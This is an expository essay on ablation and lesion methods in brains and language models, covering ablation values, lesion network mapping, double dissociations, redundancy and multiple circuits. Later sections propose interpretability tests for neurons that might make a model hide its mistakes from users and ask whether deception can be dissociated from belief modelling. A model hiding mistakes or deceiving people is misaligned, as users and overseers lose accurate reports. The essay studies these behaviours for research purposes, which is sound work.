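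Permanent lesions are not always more trustworthy. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, explains that permanently destroying either structure impairs these movements only briefly, but destroying both impairs them persistently. Recovery after one is destroyed probably means that the other took over, not that the destroyed structure had no role in eye movements. A researcher who sees a behaviour return after a lesion therefore has to examine the rest of the system to find out why.

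Hu and colleagues compare the birdsong results with self-repair in language models, where later components partly make up for an ablated one. But ablating a model is also like silencing Nif for an afternoon, because the model's weights do not change afterwards and its later layers cannot adjust as HVC did over two days. Ablating one part of a model can therefore disrupt healthy parts for as long as the ablation lasts.

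### Zero, mean and resampled values

How much an ablation disturbs the rest of a model depends on the value that replaces the removed activation. The researcher can use zero, the activation's average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its value from another prompt (resampling). In patching, the researcher chooses that other prompt for its content.

Zero is a poor way to represent the absence of a neuron whose activation is always near 2.5 in normal use. Suppose that a later neuron computes max(0, s + c − 2), where s carries the answer (0 for Stockholm, 1 for Paris) and c is a constant signal of about 2.5 from the neuron under study. The table shows what happens to the later neuron when a researcher replaces c.

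| Replacement for c | Output if s = 0 (Stockholm) | Output if s = 1 (Paris) |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 2.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (2.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Value from another prompt (2.4) | 0.4 | 1.4 |

With c at zero, the later neuron gives the same output for both cities, so the model can no longer tell Paris from Stockholm. This happens because c kept the later neuron in the range where it could respond to s. A researcher might wrongly conclude that c carried the answer. Something like this may explain the result for Yavuz's 12 neurons. Zero was about twenty times as far from their usual value as their activations normally varied, so later layers received an input unlike those they had learned to handle.

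Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average can be a value that never occurs. If a neuron is always either 0 or 4, its average of 2 may be as unusual an input to later layers as zero would be for c. The same can happen with a group of neurons. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, their average is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day.

Resampling uses only values that the model produces itself, but they may conflict with the rest of the prompt. If a researcher copies the values of 12 neurons from a question about Sweden into a question about France, most of the model is still processing France. Any fall in performance combines the effects of losing the right information and adding wrong information. Patching has this problem too, but it allows a sharper test because the researcher can predict which new answer the copied values should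 produce.

Zero ablation and resampling also measure different things, so zero ablation is not simply wrong. If a neuron were equally active on all questions about capital cities and inactive on arithmetic, zeroing it would damage answers about capitals. Resampling its activation from other capital questions would do nothing, but resampling from arithmetic problems would do damage. Both results would be correct, because the neuron helps the model handle capital questions but doesn't help it choose between capitals.

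A researcher can therefore compare the two methods to learn what kind of dependence she has found. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave the larger Qwen3-1.7B questions that require two steps of reasoning. Zeroing the 12 neurons selected for each question typically lowered the margin by 131 percent, enough to reverse the model's preference. Replacing their values with those from a different question lowered it by 137 percent. Unlike the group in the first experiment, these neurons evidently carried something that varied between questions, though the comparison doesn't show what it was.

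### The same brain network for every condition

Damage in very different places can cause the same symptom, which is awkward for anyone who expects each symptom to point to one location. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and their colleagues developed lesion network mapping to solve this problem. They proposed that the scattered lesions all disrupt a single network. The method has three steps:

1. Mark the location of each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
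2. In brain scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, measure how closely activity at that location rises and falls with activity everywhere else. This gives a map of the places that are normally connected to the lesion.
3. Combine the patients' maps, for example by keeping the places that are connected to at least 75 percent of the lesions.

More than 200 published studies have used this method, and several clinical trials use its maps to choose where to stimulate patients' brains. In December 2024, the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel noticed that the published network for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression, as he told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*). He then found much the same network in papers on migraine, insomnia and vertigo.

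van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, traced the resemblance to the arithmetic. The scans of healthy people produce one large table, C, in which C(i, r) is the strength of the connection between regions i and r. A lesion in region i simply selects row i of the table. If n patients each have a lesion in one region, the combined value for region r is

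map(r) = (C(i₁, r) + C(i₂, r) + … + C(iₙ, r)) / n

where i₁ to iₙ are the damaged regions. When these are scattered across the brain, the result approaches the average of all the rows. That average shows how strongly each region is connected to the brain as a whole, and it is the same for every condition.

A brain with four regions is enough to show the effect. Suppose regions 1, 2 and 3 have a connection of 0.1 with each other and 0.6 with region 4, the hub, and each region has a value of 1 with itself.

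| Location of the lesions | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Regions 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Regions 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The hub has the highest value every time, although no lesion touched it. If the first two rows stood for stuttering and migraine, a researcher could easily conclude that both conditions arise from the hub, and might propose stimulating it to treat them.

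Much the same is true of real maps. Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published maps and found that a few well-connected regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in as many as 74 percent of them. They also took a set of lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own actions and moved the lesions to random locations 1,000 times. The resulting maps still closely resembled the original map of the symptom, with a median correlation of 0.75 or 0.84 depending on how the locations were randomized.

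The method's developers replied that they already knew about this problem and had ways to deal with it. Their main defence is specificity testing, which compares the map for one symptom with maps for lesions that caused other symptoms and keeps only the differences. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, for example, compared 21 lesions that had caused bodily symptoms with 97 that had not, and with random locations. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), Shan Siddiqi, who works with Fox, said that van den Heuvel's team had not applied such tests. Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps do differ between conditions. Boes recommends using carefully matched comparison groups and testing whether a map predicts new patients' symptoms. Fox argues that the most important test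 for a clinician is whether the maps help patients.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues consider specificity tests largely redundant. Lesions from many different disorders are scattered across the brain, so their combined map is close to the general pattern of connections. They argue that the test therefore re-examines the same signal, comparing it with that pattern instead of with zero. This argument is unconvincing because the general pattern should be removed from the maps. In the example, subtracting the bottom row from the top row gives 0.15, 0.15, −0.30 and 0, so the hub disappears. But the remaining values mostly show where the lesions were, which the researcher already knew.

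Their stronger evidence suggests that very little may remain in practice. Of the 78 maps for which they had the original lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions, even by a lenient standard.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, had more success with a different test. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only the places where the real map exceeded the random ones. For lesions that had caused visual problems, the remaining places were still in the visual system, and for those that had caused amnesia, they included the hippocampus. No places remained for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or for artificial lesions.

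These results give both sides some support. Some maps contain information about a symptom, as Fox and Siddiqi maintain, but the usual procedure also produces convincing maps from lesions that have nothing in common. The result for vision is not strong evidence either, because lesions that cause visual problems tend to lie in the visual system anyway. Predicting which new patients will develop a symptom would be more persuasive, but Askham reports that a 2020 study of stroke patients found that the maps could not predict this.

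A lesion network map is only partly causal, even if it passes every statistical test. The lesion may have caused the symptom, but the network around it comes from correlations in healthy brains. *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* (Hirabayashi, 2026) notes that these correlations cannot show which connections produce the symptom, or whether a treatment should excite or inhibit them. It proposes answering those questions in animals before testing treatments on patients.

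### Controls for a search procedure

Li and Subramani found that methods for finding circuits can also return much the same parts whatever the task. Some MLP blocks are important for almost every task, like the hub in the brain maps.

A researcher can check whether her procedure would find a circuit even without a real difference in the data. Suppose she compares deceptive transcripts with honest ones and finds a circuit of 50 attention heads. She could then take only honest transcripts, label half of them "deceptive" at random, and repeat every step, including the selection of heads. If she gets mostly the same heads, they are either a product of the procedure or heads that matter for any conversation, and finding them is little evidence about deception.

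This is a more demanding control than the usual one of ablating random parts. A control can rule out only the alternative it imitates. Yavuz's first group of neurons easily passed the test against random neurons, which rules out that zeroing any 12 neurons would have lowered the margin, but not that these 12 supply a constant signal. Similarly, lesion network mapping studies first tested whether connections differed from zero, when they should have tested whether they differed from those of random lesions.

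### What a sound ablation study includes

Suppose a researcher compares conversations in which a model admits a mistake with conversations in which it doesn't, and finds 20 neurons that she suspects lead the model to hide its mistakes from users. When she ablates them, the model admits more mistakes.

She first needs to state what she thinks the neurons do. They might represent the fact that the model made a mistake, or suppress mention of it. Hu and colleagues recommend using such a hypothesis to predict where and when the effects of an intervention should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. If the neurons represent the mistake, ablating them should also make it harder for a probe in later layers to detect the mistake. If they only suppress mention of it, the probe should work as well as before.

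The behaviour she measures should also be narrow. A model might admit more mistakes after the ablation because it has become more apologetic or now agrees with whatever the user suggests. To distinguish these possibilities, she could test whether the model also admits mistakes it didn't make, and whether it still reports mistakes in other people's work. She should use conversations that weren't used to choose the neurons, and check that the model's general abilities are intact.

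A researcher should ablate the neurons in more than one way and report each result, including which prompts supplied the replacement values. Yavuz points out that this information is missing from a public demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*. If only zero ablation has an effect, the neurons may be supplying a constant signal. Measuring activations in later layers would show whether the ablation has pushed them outside their normal range. As in the two-neuron network, ablating a direction may be a cleaner test than ablating neurons.

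As controls, she needs to test random neurons from the same layers with activations of similar size, and to repeat the entire search with shuffled labels. She can also test the other direction by patching. If she copies the 20 activations from a conversation in which the model hid a mistake into one in which it would have admitted a similar mistake, the model should now hide it. General damage would not easily explain this result, because damage rarely produces a specific and coherent new behaviour.

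If the ablation has no effect, the neurons may still play a part in hiding mistakes, because other components may have compensated for their loss. She would have to ablate those components as well to find out.

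## What a double dissociation shows

Suppose an ablation stops a model from doing long division but leaves its addition intact. When damage impairs one task but spares another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. It is weak evidence that the damaged part serves only the first task, because the first task may be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but has trouble running. Walking also uses the knee, but puts less strain on it.

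One task may also depend on the other. H.M. could hold a conversation but could not form a lasting memory of it. If information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, any damage that disrupts short-term memory will also disrupt long-term memory, while other damage can disrupt long-term memory alone.

### Teuber's definition

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, to find out whether the temporal lobes have a specific role in telling things apart by sight. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation*, Teuber wanted one patient with temporal damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch, and another with damage somewhere else who had the opposite problem. He thought the first patient alone was not enough, since sight might just be more vulnerable. Together, two such patients form a double dissociation, as patients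 A and B do in this table of invented scores.

| Patient | Damage | Score by sight | Score by touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Temporal lobes | 40 | 95 |
| B | Another area | 95 | 40 |
| C | Slight | 90 | 70 |
| D | Severe | 20 | 40 |

Patient B has no trouble with the sight task, so patient A's low scores on it are probably not due to the task being harder. B's scores also show that the sight task does not depend on everything the touch task needs.

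Patients C and D also have opposite strengths, but they are much weaker evidence. Both tasks might depend on a single resource, such as attention. If performance by touch declines early and then levels off, while performance by sight stays steady and then drops sharply, slight damage will favour sight and severe damage will favour touch. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact. C does better than D on both tasks, which is a warning sign of such an artefact. A single resource can't explain A and B, because the patient with more of it left should do at least as well on both tasks.

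### The inference to separate modules

Many researchers went further and inferred that the two tasks depend on separate modules, meaning components that work somewhat independently. In the classic case, which Medler (2005) describes, Broca's patients understood speech fairly well but could hardly speak, while Wernicke's patients spoke but understood little, so speaking and understanding seemed to have separate modules.

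The inference assumes that both patients had the same mental structure before their injuries. A researcher can easily guarantee this in a language model by making different ablations in two identical copies, but the inference can still fail.

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. This is a double dissociation, even though the same digestive system handles both foods. Similarly, two tasks can share nearly all their mechanisms, and damage to a small part that only one of them needs can still eliminate that task and leave the other intact.

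Two tasks can dissociate even when they normally use the same parts, because each task has different substitutes for those parts. Picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write legibly, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick the fruit.

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticized the assumption that undamaged components go on working as before, which she called the locality assumption. One of her examples was patients who lose knowledge of living things but keep most of their other knowledge. Damage to visual knowledge could explain this without a separate store of facts about living things, because people may know animals mainly by their appearance and tools mainly by their use. If visual knowledge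 also helps to activate other facts about an animal, a patient might be unable to recall what it eats even though the damage spared that fact. Farah argued that in this case and two others, dropping the locality assumption leads to more plausible conclusions about the normal mind.

Farah's alternative treats the mind as distributed and interactive, but one can reject locality without accepting both claims. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a reply to Farah, points out that many theorists had already done so.

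### Plaut's network

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) presented a counterexample, a network that Plaut and Tim Shallice had built to model deep dyslexia. Patients with this reading disorder may read "river" as "ocean" and usually find concrete words easier than abstract ones.

The network in *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) pronounces a written word by way of its meaning. Letter units activate 10 intermediate units, which activate 98 semantic units. Each semantic unit stands for a property, such as being alive. The semantic units also connect to 10 "clean-up" units, which connect back to them, and this loop pulls a roughly correct pattern towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. A second network then converts the meaning into sounds.

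*Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes a network that learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". The concrete words had an average of 18.2 semantic properties and the abstract words 4.7, a difference based on evidence that people can say more about what concrete words refer to.

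Plaut and Shallice damaged the network by removing a random share of one set of connections. They repeated this 50 times for each set at each level of damage. The table compares two of their lesions with two patients, P.W. and C.A.V.

| Network or patient | Concrete words read correctly (%) | Abstract words read correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged network | 100 | 100 |
| Network without 20% of letter-to-intermediate connections | 52.7 | 25.4 |
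| Network without 70% of semantic-to-clean-up connections | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| P.W. | 67 | 13 |
| C.A.V. | 36 | 55 |

Each lesion leaves the network better at one kind of word than the other lesion does, so a single resource can't explain the double dissociation. Yet no part of the network is reserved for concrete or abstract words. Concrete words have many properties, so they engage the clean-up loop strongly, and the loop can repair errors that arise on the way from letters to meaning. Abstract words get less help from the loop, so damage to the direct path impairs reading of them more than of concrete words, while damage to the loop impairs it less. The advantage for abstract words appears only when the loop is badly damaged. With only 20 percent of the same clean-up connections missing, the network read 78.9 percent of concrete words and 78.8 percent of abstract ones.

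Bullinaria replies that the direct path and the clean-up loop are different parts that contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and that whether to call them modules is a matter of definition. This seems right, and it suggests that someone who saw only the scores could correctly conclude from the double dissociation that the two lesions had damaged parts with different roles. But she would be wrong to call one part the store of abstract words.

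Malharin and colleagues found a case that is harder to dismiss this way. They built a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to semantic units and the semantic units connected to each other. They trained ten versions and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed 10 to 80 percent of the connections from letter units to semantic units. Most networks became worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some became worse at concrete words. Two patients can therefore form a double dissociation even if both have damage to the same set of connections.

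This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because Malharin and colleagues counted any network that did worse on one kind of word, even if the difference was small. With 100 random lesions, a few exceptions are unsurprising. But neuropsychologists also pick out exceptional patients. When Plaut and Shallice published their model, C.A.V. was the only known patient with his pattern of reading.

Network size also matters, because a single unit in a small network can be important enough to act as a module. Bullinaria and Chater found that apparent double dissociations became single ones as they enlarged their networks, with regular items surviving damage better than exceptions. Plaut averaged over 50 lesions, so his results are unlikely to be accidents of this kind, although some layers of his network had only 10 units. Bullinaria also found that damage throughout a larger network could produce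 a genuine double dissociation between common exceptions and rare regular items, so even in a large network a double dissociation doesn't guarantee separate modules.

### The defence of dissociations

Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". Davies argues that neuropsychologists do not need it to be proof. Like other scientists, they infer the best explanation of their evidence, so they have to compare a theory with separate modules against theories like Plaut's. A network that produces the same scores without modules gives them another explanation to consider, but the scores are still informative.

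Chater accepts that dissociations still constrain theories, and thinks even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories can't account for it. Bullinaria describes a patient, W.B., who could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some networks that handle all words by a single route can't reproduce this pattern, so W.B. is evidence against them regardless of what other patients can do.

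### Aphasia in language models

Researchers have ablated language models to try to reproduce the disorders that Broca and Wernicke described. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on 11 models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen3.5. The models had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Clinicians give both tasks to people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage.

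The researchers trained a classifier on patients' transcripts to recognise broken, ungrammatical speech (Broca's aphasia) and fluent speech that makes little sense (Wernicke's aphasia). They also trained it to recognise output that only a broken machine would produce, such as endless loops. They then zeroed the attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the output resembled the target disorder. They removed heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50 percent, then restored any whose removal was not needed.

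The search found a suitable set of heads for Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and for Wernicke's in 17. With 101 heads removed, for example, Llama-2-13B-chat could produce only fragments such as "to tell a tale of Ct..", though its output still indicated that it knew the story.

The heads for the two disorders overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, 54 percent of the heads in the smaller set were typically also in the larger one. Across 13 such pairs of sets, the overlap was about three times what chance would predict. When removing a head made the output more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the output more like Wernicke's too, with a typical rank correlation of 0.93.

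Overlap alone does not rule out a double dissociation, as Chater's allergies show, but the models' other answers are stronger evidence against one. When the researchers gave models with Broca or Wernicke lesions a new prompt, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended disorder. Lesions also typically lowered scores on a short test of comprehension and repetition from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. The search had evidently found ways to make one answer look like a patient's speech while damaging language in general, and it did not find separate parts for grammar and meaning.

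Steering worked better. The researchers derived a direction for each disorder from the transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, and added it to an intact model. On new prompts, experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it and in 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. They recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of 76 steered towards Broca's. The difference between the disorders may therefore be easier to find in directions than in sets of heads. As with other steering results, though, the model's normal fluency may not depend on those directions.

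*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether comprehension and production can be impaired independently. The researchers ablated one attention head, or one layer's attention or MLP block, at a time and scored the two abilities separately. They later withdrew two of their measures because one had no fixed scale and the other was distorted by a term that both scores shared. Any double dissociation that relies on partial losses has a similar problem, because losing ten points on one test may not reflect the same amount of damage as losing ten on another.

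### Grammar and reasoning

There is better evidence that language models separate grammar from reasoning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammar and similar tasks overlapped little with circuits for tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts, but also little with each other, so there was no sign of a single grammar region. However, a circuit for one grammar task did better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning tasks.

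In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to Teuber's, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they identified the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons that seemed most important. They replaced those neurons' activations with values from a version of the problem with a different answer, then measured the model's accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

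| Neurons ablated | Average fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind (%) | Average fall on tasks of other kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

On average, these figures show a double dissociation between language and reasoning. With their language neurons ablated, the models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason. Ablating the neurons for physical reasoning led them to wrong conclusions, which they stated in well-formed sentences. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results.

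Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, which could have created the pattern. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Vocabulary alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the larger models separate them.

The results don't show that the models use separate machinery for each kind of task. Han and colleagues looked for neurons whose activation changed between two versions of a problem, so they would have missed constant signals that many tasks may share, such as the one from Yavuz's 12 neurons. Language and arithmetic could dissociate even if they shared most of their machinery.

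### Deception and modelling beliefs

A safety researcher might want to know whether a model has a mechanism for deception that is separate from its general ability to infer what people believe. A double dissociation would require two ablations. One would stop the model from deceiving people but leave it able to answer questions about their beliefs, such as where someone will look for keys that were moved while she was out. The other would impair those answers but leave deception intact.

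Nobody appears to have published such a test. Han and colleagues ablated neurons for social reasoning, but compared them with neurons for language and other kinds of reasoning, not deception. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how models track characters' beliefs. The models store a reference to a piece of information and later follow it to retrieve the information. The researchers hope such work will help detect deception, but their experiments cover only belief tracking, which is half of what the test requires.

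The full double dissociation may be impossible, because deceiving someone deliberately involves giving them a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for this reason, psychologists have treated deception as evidence that a person can represent another's beliefs. If deception requires belief modelling, destroying belief modelling should also destroy deception, just as damage to short-term memory would disrupt long-term memory if long-term memory depended on it. A model that kept saying false things after losing the ability to model beliefs might be following a simpler habit, such as repeating a cover story from its training. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly warns that researchers cannot identify a deceptive mechanism from a model's behaviour alone.

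A single dissociation, in which deception disappears and belief modelling survives, might therefore be the most a researcher could expect. She would then have to rule out that deception is simply harder. She could choose belief questions that are about as difficult for the intact model as the deception task, and look for an ablation that impairs them more than it impairs equally demanding tasks that don't involve beliefs. She should also check that the ablation that removes deception spares complicated honest tasks, such as explaining a mistake to someone who has misunderstood it. If the model can still do these, the ablation has removed something more specific than the ability to handle difficult conversations.

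## Redundancy, degeneracy and circuits that are not unique

When an ablation changes nothing, the ablated part may do nothing, or something else may be able to do its job. Biologists call the second case redundancy if the replacement is a copy of the original, and degeneracy if it has a different structure. A spare bicycle is redundant, while a bicycle and a bus pass are degenerate ways of getting to work. The difference matters in practice because copies tend to fail together, as two bicycles would on an icy road where a bus might still run.

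Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology. Their examples, summarized in *Multistability and metastability*, range from the genetic code, where several triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid, to conversation, where people can convey the same message in many ways. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* describes an example from Eve Marder's work on the small network of neurons that produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Two computer models of this network had completely different ion channels and synapses but fired in the same pattern. Real animals also produce the same rhythm with networks that differ between individuals.

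*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* distinguishes redundancy and degeneracy from multifunctionality, in which one component serves several functions. A system can have all three. One attention head might copy names and close brackets, while another could copy names if the first were missing.

### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure of each, based on mutual information. The mutual information I(X; O) is the number of bits that X reveals about an output O. If X reveals the result of a fair coin toss, for example, it carries 1 bit. For a system X with n elements, the measures are

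R = I(X₁; O) + I(X₂; O) + … + I(Xₙ; O) − I(X; O)

D = the sum, for k = 1 to n, of Īₖ − (k/n)·I(X; O)

where Īₖ is the average information that a group of k elements carries about the output. Redundancy, R, is the amount by which the elements' separate contributions exceed what the whole system carries. Degeneracy, D, compares each group with its proportional share, (k/n)·I(X; O), and is large when small groups carry much more than their share.

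Suppose two elements are copies of one fair bit, and the output equals that bit. Each element carries 1 bit, and so does the pair, so R = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A single element's share is half a bit and the pair's is 1 bit, so D = (1 − ½) + (1 − 1) = ½ bit.

It may seem odd that identical copies have any degeneracy. In a system of two elements, however, D is always half of R, whatever the elements are like. The measures can only come apart when there are three or more:

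| System | Bits carried by one element | By two | By all three | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each element carries two of three bits | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the three elements carry bits a and b, b and c, and c and a. No two are alike, but the system can lose any one without losing information. Degeneracy is two thirds of redundancy here, compared with half for the copies. The measures reflect how information overlaps, not whether the elements differ in structure, so they only partly capture what Edelman and Gally meant by degeneracy.

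Tononi and his colleagues wanted to measure influence rather than correlation, so they calculated the mutual information while injecting random activity into the elements. The difference matters when one element is only a backup. Suppose the output follows the first copy of the bit and would follow the second only if the first fell silent. Ordinary mutual information still gives a redundancy of 1 bit. But random activity in the second copy would not affect the output, so the perturbed versions of R and D are both zero. Neither the ordinary nor the perturbed measures identify the second copy as a backup, and a researcher would have to silence the first copy to discover that it is one.

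### Functions without a necessary area

Neuroscientists once hoped to find the brain area responsible for a function by using lesions to show which areas were necessary and brain scans to show which were sufficient, as Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) recount in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*. In 2002 Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that degeneracy undermines this plan.

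A reader might recognise the word "ship" as a whole or sound it out letter by letter. If different brain systems support these methods and either is enough, a person with damage to one system can still read the word. Lesion studies would then make each system seem unnecessary, although a person who lost both could not read the word. Reading it requires at least one of the two systems, and no single brain area corresponds to that requirement. Genon and colleagues write that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for a function.

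The same problem can produce conflicting results in studies of healthy people. Genon and colleagues give the example of remembering that two items belong together. A person can store the pair as a single unit or as two linked items, and the hippocampus is more likely to be involved when the items are linked. Whether a study finds a role for the hippocampus may therefore depend on which strategy its volunteers use.

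Damaging two systems separately and then together can reveal such alternatives, as it did for the two brain structures that trigger rapid eye movements.

### Motor planning in two hemispheres

Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda and colleagues found another case in mice in 2016. A mouse felt the position of a pole with its whiskers and, after a short delay, licked left or right to report the position. During the delay, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), part of the frontal cortex, fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick.

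The researchers used light to silence ALM in one hemisphere early in the delay. When the light went off, the activity that predicted the correct lick quickly returned, and the mice usually still chose correctly. When they silenced both hemispheres, this activity did not return and the mice performed much worse. A hemisphere silenced alone had evidently recovered the plan from the other. After the researchers cut the fibres connecting the hemispheres, each could still maintain planning activity on its own.

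This is close to redundancy in the strict sense, since the two areas are near mirror images, but it is not perfect. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* describes earlier experiments in which silencing one side during the delay made mice more likely to lick towards that side. Recovery takes time, so the unsilenced side probably helps less if the silencing continues until the mouse has to move.

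### Self-repair in language models

GPT-2 small recovers from the loss of its name mover heads because backup heads take over. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar recovery in a larger model when it recalled facts. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might encourage such redundancy, but this model was trained without it.

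Self-repair of this kind distorts the results of ablation. Suppose, for example, that a head adds 3 units to the score of "Mary" relative to "John". Removing the head lowers this difference by only 1 unit, because later components make up for the other 2.

| Condition | Head | Later components | Rest of the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Head removed | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
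| Later components removed | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Head removed, later components held at usual values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A researcher who ranked components by the effect of removing them would place this head below one that adds 1.5 units and has no backup. Removing either the head or the later components causes a loss of 1 unit, but removing both causes a loss of 4. As with the mice, removing both reveals redundancy that the separate removals miss. Another solution, shown in the bottom row, is to hold the later components at their usual values while removing the head. The later components then cannot compensate, and the full loss of 3 units appears.

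The extra 2 units can appear without a spare part. Two heads in the indirect object circuit lower the score of the correct name, partly in response to earlier components that raise it. If one of these heads normally subtracts 2 units, removing the name mover gives it less to suppress, and the 2 units come back. The model also rescales the residual stream before it computes the final scores, so removing one large contribution makes the others count for more. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that this rescaling explains some self-repair. They also found that self-repair varies greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than makes up for the loss. Self-repair therefore suggests redundancy or degeneracy but doesn't prove either.

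### Two circuits for the same task

A backup head matters mainly when something else has failed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that an intact model contains many different circuits for the same task. It argues that circuit research has assumed, usually without saying so, that each ability has a unique or nearly unique mechanism.

Their method turns the search for a circuit into a training problem. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its components, and each one gets an adjustable number that determines whether the circuit keeps it. Training changes only these numbers, not the model's weights. It minimizes

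L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap

The fidelity term penalizes wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalizes keeping many connections. The completeness term penalizes a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. These three terms come from DiscoGP, an existing method. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which penalizes any connection that an earlier circuit already uses. Each constant λ sets the weight of its term.

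Chen and colleagues also set every connection outside the circuit to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages, and they call a circuit that works under the stricter condition a "sheaf".

On the indirect object task, the method found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 of their combined 2,351 connections, or 4.1 percent. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On other tasks involving grammar and Python code, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 percent.

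The two circuits differ much less in their components than in their wiring. Each includes about 70 percent of the model's components (counting parts of attention heads separately), and the two sets overlap by 64.2 percent. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54 percent. Someone who thinks of a circuit as a set of heads would therefore consider the circuits similar but wired differently.

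The penalty also accounts for much of the difference in wiring. When Chen and colleagues ran the search twice without it, changing only the random starting point, the two circuits overlapped by 18.5 percent. This is about ten times the overlap expected by chance, so the search tends to find some of the same connections.

### The three-connection circuit

If a task has many circuits, they might still share a small core. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times with the overlap penalty and found that 11 of the 7,382 connections used across the circuits appeared in every one. They present this overlap as negligible, but each circuit kept only about 3 percent of the model's connections, so we would expect none to appear in all 20 by chance. With only these 11 connections, the model also produced the right name more than 90 percent of the time.

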